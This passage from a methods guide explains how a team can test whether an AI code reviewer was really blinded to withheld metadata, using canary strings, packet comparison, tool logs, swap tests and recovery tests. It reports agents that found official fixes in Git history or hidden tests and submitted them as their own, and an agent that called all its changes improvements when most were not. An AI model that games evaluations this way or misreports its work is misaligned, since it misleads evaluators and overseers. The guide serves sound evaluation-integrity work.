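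Stripping can also break the build. Some Python builds derive the version number from Git tags, which the new repository lacks. `git archive` leaves out submodules, which are other repositories that a project includes by reference. Tests may need a variable missing from the empty environment or a download that the closed network blocks. The reviewer may then blame Mara for a failure that the stripping caused. To catch this, the team can build and test the "before" version in both the stripped and the ordinary environment and compare the results.

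The remaining drawback is the work of maintaining the list of permitted material, inspecting the name matches and updating the export whenever the project changes its tools. A second stage also adds model calls. In Singh's experiment, Claude wrote an average of 1,279 tokens per judgment in the ordinary single call and 4,183 in the two-call version. A benchmark's builders strip each item once and can reuse the packets for years, whereas a team that reviews live changes has to strip every pull request.

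## Testing that the information was withheld

Mara's team can check its stripping by searching the model's input for the withheld information or by looking for that information's effects on the model's answers. Searching the input gives stronger evidence, because text is either there or not, whereas verdicts also vary by chance. But a search finds only what somebody thought to look for, so the team still needs to test the answers. Most published examples of these checks come from agents that write code or do other tasks, but the methods also apply to reviewers.

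### Canaries in every withheld field

A canary is a unique made-up string that the team plants in a withheld field. If the string appears in the review packet, that field has leaked. The team makes a copy of the shop's repository on the same platform and opens pull requests there from an account called `zqauthor81f4`, on a branch called `zqbranch3c07`, with other canaries in the commit messages, review comments and test log. The CI status can't hold a canary because it can only take a few fixed values, such as "passed" or "failed", but the check's name can hold one.

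The team then runs the reviewer as usual and searches everything the model received, including the output of its tools. It should record the requests just before they reach the model, in case other software adds to the prompt along the way. The record must also cover the whole review. In Shakhabov's experiment, the software dropped the oldest tool results from the model's input when the input grew too long, but kept them in a log. A search of only the last request would have missed those results.

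A log can also contain text that the model never saw. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes its own tests without access to the official ones. An audit found references to the official tests only in results that the software recorded after the agents finished, not in the agents' working logs.

The search needs a positive control, a run with stripping turned off, in which it should find every canary. If the search misses `zqauthor81f4` when the author's name is in the prompt, a later search that finds nothing is not evidence that the name was withheld. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, used a similar control for an agent that was not supposed to see how simulated users scored its work. At every run, they confirmed that the host computer could fetch the hidden data and that the agent could not. They also searched for a canary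 after each cycle of work and found none.

Suppose 300 reviews contain no canary. If each review leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean reviews is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such reviews leak. For n clean reviews, the limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 clean reviews. With 54 clean cycles, the number in Park and Choi's main comparison, the limit would be about 5%.

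The reviews also have to be varied, because a status badge on one project's front page can leak into every review of that project and no others. If all 300 reviews come from ten projects, they may amount to only ten independent trials, and ten trials without a leak can only rule out leak rates above 26%. For a similar reason, Xie and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of their results by resampling whole pull requests instead of single snapshots.

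Canaries miss information that changes form. The team can search for encoded or shortened versions of a canary string, but not for every paraphrase, such as "the author's failed first attempt" in another model's summary. Canaries also miss real values outside the planted fields, such as the name in `TODO(mara)`. The team should therefore search real packets for real names, email addresses and phrases such as "tests pass".

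Saved packets also help after a leak. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, withheld each citation's web address so that a tool could not just check whether the link worked. A side script still put the address into some prompts. The researchers audited their records and limited the damage to 7 of 1,119 entries.

Kim and colleagues also put marker strings in the benchmark's published metadata. If a later model reproduces one of these strings, it has probably trained on the benchmark. Failure to reproduce them doesn't rule this out, because models don't memorise all their training data.

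### The same packet from different facts

Some leaks contain no telltale string. For example, the software might list files in a different order for each author, or write a shorter prompt when CI has failed. To catch these, the team prepares the same pull request twice, once as Mara's with passing CI and once as a stranger's with failing CI. The two packets should match byte for byte, which the team can check quickly by comparing their hashes (short fingerprints computed from the whole content).

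If the packets match, nothing in them depends on the swapped values. Security researchers call this property noninterference. If the packets differ, the first difference usually points to the fault. The test needs no model calls, so a benchmark's builders can run it on every item.

Request numbers and clock times change from run to run, and these harmless differences will prevent a match at first. The team should hold these values constant or remove them. Ignoring them in the comparison is riskier, because a file's date may be the real date of Mara's commit.

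The comparison can't detect anything that the swap leaves unchanged. If Mara's description still contains "All tests pass now", both packets include the sentence and match. The same goes for `TODO(mara)`. A search for real values would find both strings, so the team needs the two checks together.

A model with tools chooses what to look up and may choose differently each time, so the team can instead run a fixed list of commands in both environments, such as `git log`, `git blame`, `env` (which prints the environment variables) and a listing of file dates. Their output should match too. This checks only the listed commands, and a model may use others.

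### What the tool log can prove

For each review, the team uses the tool log to count the model's attempts to reach the commit history, the hosting platform and the web, and notes which ones succeeded.

A test has to cover every route to the withheld information, because there is often more than one. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that found the official fix with a single search of the Git history, though a web search could also have found it. Package managers, which download ready-made software, are a less obvious route. NIST, the US standards institute, found agents that used them to install newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

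In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) audited coding agents on 91 tasks. Before each run, their software deleted later commits and checked whether any could still be retrieved. In 12 cases one could, and the software stopped the run before the agent started. The researchers then searched 386 saved logs and found five more leaks, in each of which the agent had opened an older commit that changed a file involved in the official fix. They found no visits to code-hosting sites in those logs.

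Bhola and colleagues confirmed the five cases by hand and excluded them whether or not the agent had solved the task. They published a list of the excluded runs with the evidence for each exclusion. Removing the five changed each reported result by less than one percentage point.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses a cruder rule. When the researchers could not switch off an agent's history commands, they counted a success as a failure if the log contained `git log` or `git show`. This rule penalises harmless lookups and misses agents that use `git blame`. It also puts models that tend to read history at a disadvantage.

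The results of automatic searches should be checked. In a run described in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), a pattern search flagged an agent for reading an environment variable. A closer reading showed that this was harmless because it happened in a script the agent had written to check its own work. But the same agent had also found the official solution and the hidden tests in a temporary folder and submitted the official patch as its own.

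Even a careful search for uses of leaked information gives only a lower bound. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* measured the share of tasks that a model solved after opening the exact commit with the official fix. The table compares this share with the drop in the model's score when the researchers removed later commits.

| Model | Tasks solved after opening the official fix | Drop in score without later commits, in points |
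|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.3% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.3% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0% | 1.1 |

Opus's score dropped more than its logged lookups can explain. One possible reason is that `git log -p` prints the content of many commits without the model naming any of them, so the search would not have counted it. GPT-5.4's score dropped less than its lookups would suggest, probably because it could have solved some of those tasks without the fix. The small drop for GPT-5.3 Codex may be chance.

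A low count is therefore only mildly reassuring. NIST attributed at least 0.1% of its logged SWE-bench Verified runs to solutions found through outside information. It also saw Claude Opus 4 look at later commits, though never at the official fix for the task it was working on. NIST cites a test by the evaluation company Scale AI in which blocking one website that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. These figures come from different models and tasks, but they show why a team should also compare results with a route to the information open and closed.

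*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports such a comparison. While inspecting the task environments by hand, the researchers noticed that their cleaning software had removed later commits only from Python projects. In projects in other languages, it had deleted only the link to the online repository, leaving the full history on the local disk. They fixed this and reran eight models on 300 tasks. No model scored higher than before, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

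If the log contains no attempts to reach the withheld information, nobody has tested the block. The team should add some runs in which the prompt tells the model to try every way of reaching it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* shows how much the prompt can matter. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5 27B scored 47.4% with later commits available and 47.7% without them. When the prompt told it to read the history, it scored 55.5% with them available. Some of that gain may have come from older commits it was allowed to read, but the search of its logs found that many of its solutions relied on later ones.

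### Swapping a signal and comparing verdicts

In a swap test, the team has the model review the same code twice, with opposite values of a signal, and compares the verdicts. The team changes the value on the hosting platform so that the stripping software handles it as it would in real use. If the two packets are identical, any difference between the verdicts is due to chance. The test is most useful when the team cannot record the whole packet, for example because a commercial reviewer runs on another company's servers.

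*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies models that compare summaries, uses a fuller design with five conditions: no label, the true label, the opposite label, a placebo, and a label that the model sees only afterwards. In code review, the placebo could be a meaningless build number, which is worth including because any extra text may change a verdict. Zhao and colleagues found that distracting material in the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on generated tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes reruns with invented metadata for AI-assisted review of research code, but has not tried them yet.

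A standard way to analyse the verdicts is McNemar's test, which Shahriar and colleagues used. It ignores every item whose verdict stayed the same and asks whether the changes lean in one direction. Take the 27 verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in their experiment when the prompt named a different author, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. If the author had no average effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 15 is

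p = 2 × P(12 or fewer heads in 27 tosses) ≈ 0.70

GPT-5.2 changed about as many verdicts as Claude (28 versus 27), but 23 went one way and 5 the other, which gives p ≈ 0.001 on McNemar's test. The test clearly separates the two models, but only by how lopsided their changes were. It doesn't show whether the author label caused Claude's changes.

The result is not strong evidence that the average effect is zero. The net difference for Claude is three functions out of 435, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.0 percentage points in one direction to 1.6 in the other. At the same rate of changed verdicts, a team would need about 1,200 functions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true net effect of two points.

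To find out whether the label caused changes that cancel out, the team has to run each version at least twice. Suppose the model flags a certain function with probability a under one label and b under the other. Two reviews with different labels disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two reviews with the same label disagree, on average over the two labels, with probability a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). The first minus the second is

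(a − b)²

A square cannot be negative, so opposite effects on different functions add up instead of cancelling.

Barkhordar and Thapa's results suggest how many verdicts might change by chance. When they repeated one of their runs six months later with the same prompt, at the least random setting, 97.5% of the answers to items in the same order were unchanged. Their task was recognising code, but if Claude's verdicts on vulnerabilities were equally stable, about 11 of the 435 would change between identical runs. The label might then have caused about 16 of the 27 changes. If identical runs also produced 27 changes, there would be no sign that the label influenced the verdicts.

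Shahriar and colleagues repeated their experiment three times on 180 vulnerable and 180 fixed functions, excluding Gemini, to calculate how much each recall gap varied between runs. This shows whether an average is stable, but the average hides opposite changes in every repeat.

A swap test also needs a positive control, in which the team turns off stripping and repeats the swap. If the verdicts still don't change, the test was too weak to detect a leak. The control works best with a strong signal. When Shahriar and colleagues combined forged commit details with a fabricated scan report, a reviewer missed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously caught. If a test can't detect an effect of that kind, the team should not trust it to detect a smaller one.

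### Guessing the withheld information

In a recovery test, a model tries to guess the withheld information from the stripped packet, for example which of ten developers wrote the change or whether CI passed. If it does no better than chance, that model could not recover the information, but a stronger one might. Barkhordar and Thapa's trained classifier could still identify authors from code that general-purpose models could no longer attribute, so it's worth training a small classifier as well.

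Teams can easily misjudge how well a model would score without recognizing its own work. In one of Barkhordar and Thapa's tests, only a third of the solutions were the model's own, so a model that always denied authorship would have been right 66.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it would give that model only 50%. Barkhordar and Thapa also compared the models with seven simple rules, such as "choose the longer solution". If a rule does as well as the model, the team can start by checking the clue that the rule uses.

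A score far below chance is also a warning that the reviewer can tell developers apart. Barkhordar and Thapa asked some judges about the same pair of solutions twice, once for each author. A judge that guesses at random gives compatible answers, assigning a different solution to each author, half the time. One that can tell the styles apart but swaps the names gives compatible but wrong answers nearly every time. Such a reviewer has worked out which changes the same developer wrote, so it could still treat one developer's work differently from another's.

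The test needs many guesses, because with only 100 yes-or-no guesses, chance alone can produce scores from about 40% to 60%. Reliably detecting a true accuracy of 55% takes almost 800 guesses. The test is also unreliable if the question gives away the answer, as happened when Barkhordar and Thapa's prompt listed the names in the same order as the solutions.

A reviewer can guess withheld information correctly even when nothing has leaked. If a diff deletes a closing bracket, a competent reviewer can tell that the build failed. Google's human reviewers recognised many authors from the nature of the change. These clues can't be removed without removing the code itself.

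The team can separate leakage from this sort of inference by giving one guesser only the code and another the full stripped packet. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Input | Failed builds recognised | Passing builds recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| Full stripped packet | 74% | 88% | 81% |

The guesser that sees only the code reaches 70% by inference, so the extra 11 points must come from something else in the packet, perhaps a sentence about tests in the descriptions.

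Builds that failed for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a full server disk or a download timeout, offer a cleaner test. The team mixes these with passing builds of similar changes and asks the model to tell them apart. The code provides no clue, so accuracy clearly above 50% points to a leak. Such failures may be scarce, and somebody has to confirm the cause of each one.

A team can't test whether a benchmark's outcome has leaked by having a reviewer guess it from the full packet. If the task is to predict whether maintainers merged a change, for example, a good reviewer should be able to do that from the code. The team has to remove the code and check whether the outcome can still be guessed from what remains.

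### Scores without any code

A metadata-only baseline is a small classifier that predicts the benchmark's answers from the withheld fields alone. Its score indicates how much those fields reveal about the answers. In the hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 pull requests described earlier, the rule "passed means merge" had a balanced accuracy of 72.5%, so a reviewer that saw a leaked CI status could score fairly well without understanding code. If the baseline scores 50%, the withheld fields probably reveal little, although they could still sway the reviewer.

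In the second step, the team also removes the diff and the files from the stripped packets, and the reviewer must still give a verdict. With 100 defective and 100 sound items, a reviewer without useful information should score between about 43% and 57%. A score of 65% would mean that the rest of the packet contains clues about which items are defective.

This check can catch leaks that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't depend on a list of strings or fields. It can't identify the cause of a result, though, and the cause may not be a leak. For example, a title or description containing "Quick hack, will clean up later" is a fair reason to suspect a change. Running the check again without titles and descriptions shows how much they contribute to the result.

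Training a classifier on what remains of the packets is also worthwhile, because the classifier could detect traces of how the items were collected, such as the style-checker header in MathlibPR. The team should train it on some projects and test it on others, or it may succeed just by recognising the project.

Neither version detects leaks that depend on the code. A model that remembers a rejected pull request from its training data may need to see the diff before it recognises it. Removing the code hides that problem, so the team still has to compare results on items from before and after the model's training cutoff.

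### The reviewer's own account

Asking the model whether the CI status influenced its review provides little useful evidence, although it is much easier than running any of these tests. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and answers labelled as human over those labelled as machine-written, but their explanations never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* concludes that checking models' stated reasons would miss much of this bias.

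Models can be just as unreliable about their own results. Park and Choi's agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of cases. Its descriptions therefore gave no indication of which changes had helped.

Xie and colleagues required their reviewing agents to list the files and searches they had used. The list may help a reader follow the review, but it can't replace a log because the agent writes it. The researchers also instructed the agents not to consult the Git history, and only a log could confirm that the agents complied.

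A statement that the model used a signal deserves more attention than a statement that it did not. If a review says "CI is green" when the team withheld the build status, the model either guessed or found out, and the recorded packet should show which.

### What to report

Publishing the packets and logs lets others recheck the result when someone discovers a new kind of leak. NIST cites SWE-bench, whose public logs let users later assess how much the Git history flaw had affected its leaderboard. A team that can't publish private code can still report the figures below. The example entries are invented.

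| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Information withheld and kept | Withheld: author, dates, CI status. Kept: title, purpose, code, tests |
| Reviewer | Model version, full prompt, tools, settings and dates of the runs |
| Canary search | 0 leaks in 300 reviews of 300 projects, so at most about 1%. All 9 canaries appeared with stripping off |
| Packet comparison | 300 of 300 pairs identical, as was the output of 20 fixed commands |
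| Tool log | 14 attempts to reach the history, platform or web, all blocked |
| Excluded runs | 6, each with its reason and evidence, chosen without regard to the verdict |
| Swap test | 11 changes one way and 9 the other, compared with 19 between identical runs. With stripping off, 31 and 8 |
| Recovery test, CI status | Balanced accuracy of 70% from the code alone and 71% from the full packet |
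| Metadata-only baseline | Balanced accuracy of 72% from the withheld fields |
| Run without code | Balanced accuracy of 51% on 200 defective and 200 sound items |
| Items newer than the model | Accuracy on items from before and after the end of its training |
| Known gaps | Test files suggest some earlier CI results |
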